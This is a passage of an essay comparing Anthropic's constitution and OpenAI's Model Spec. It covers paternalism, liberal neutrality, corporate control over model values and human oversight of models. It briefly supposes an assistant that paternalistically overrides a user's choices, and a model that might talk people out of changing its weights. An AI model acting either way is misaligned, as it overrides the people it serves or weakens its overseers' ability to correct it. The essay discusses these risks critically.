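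Helping users still involves some view of what is good for them. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish helpfulness from naively following instructions or pleasing the user, and say it should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". OpenAI gives the example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. It wants the model to raise the point when appropriate and leave the decision to the user. It says a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism.

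This is sensible for an email, but harder cases test how liberal the documents are. The woman who wants her elders to choose her husband might ask an assistant to help her write to them. An assistant that respects her decision will help with the letter, perhaps after checking that nobody is forcing her. This is close to Rawls's liberalism, which protects people's freedom to choose without requiring them to value choosing. An assistant that aims to strengthen her ability to choose for herself might keep encouraging her to make up her own mind. That is closer to Mill's liberalism, and she could fairly complain that the assistant was promoting a way of life she had rejected.

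OpenAI's stated value could support either reading. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The woman's letter is a difficult case, and how an assistant handles it will probably depend more on its training than on the wording.

Both documents seem to adopt a liberal view of how an assistant should treat people, while mostly leaving open what makes a life worth living. The monk and the entrepreneur could both accept that view, but like Rawls's institutions, it won't be neutral in its effects. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use AI systems each month. If assistants gently invite all of them to think again before they defer to a parent or a priest, ways of life that depend on deference may become harder to sustain.

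The companies also make the final decisions. Askell and Carlsmith call the constitution the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. OpenAI writes the Spec and lets developers and users direct the model within the boundaries it sets. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a "democratic deficit" in which a handful of scientists largely decide the values of the leading models. The public consultations reduce this deficit somewhat, but the companies decide which suggestions to accept.

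Both companies at least want people to be able to correct their models, which is necessary if anyone is to revise a measure later. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical principles for now, because training may have given it mistaken values that it can't recognise. A model that behaved this way wouldn't try to talk the residents out of changing the weights in year five. But Askell and Carlsmith reserve this oversight for "appropriately sanctioned humans", which probably wouldn't include thirty monks in a valley.

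A council that used either company's model to divide its budget would also have to tell it what the budget should achieve. The model might ask good questions, point out that nobody had consulted the monks, and refuse to lie to them. But if the council then told it to give comfort 60 per cent of the weight, its makers' respect for human agency would not obviously stop it from calculating a budget on that basis.
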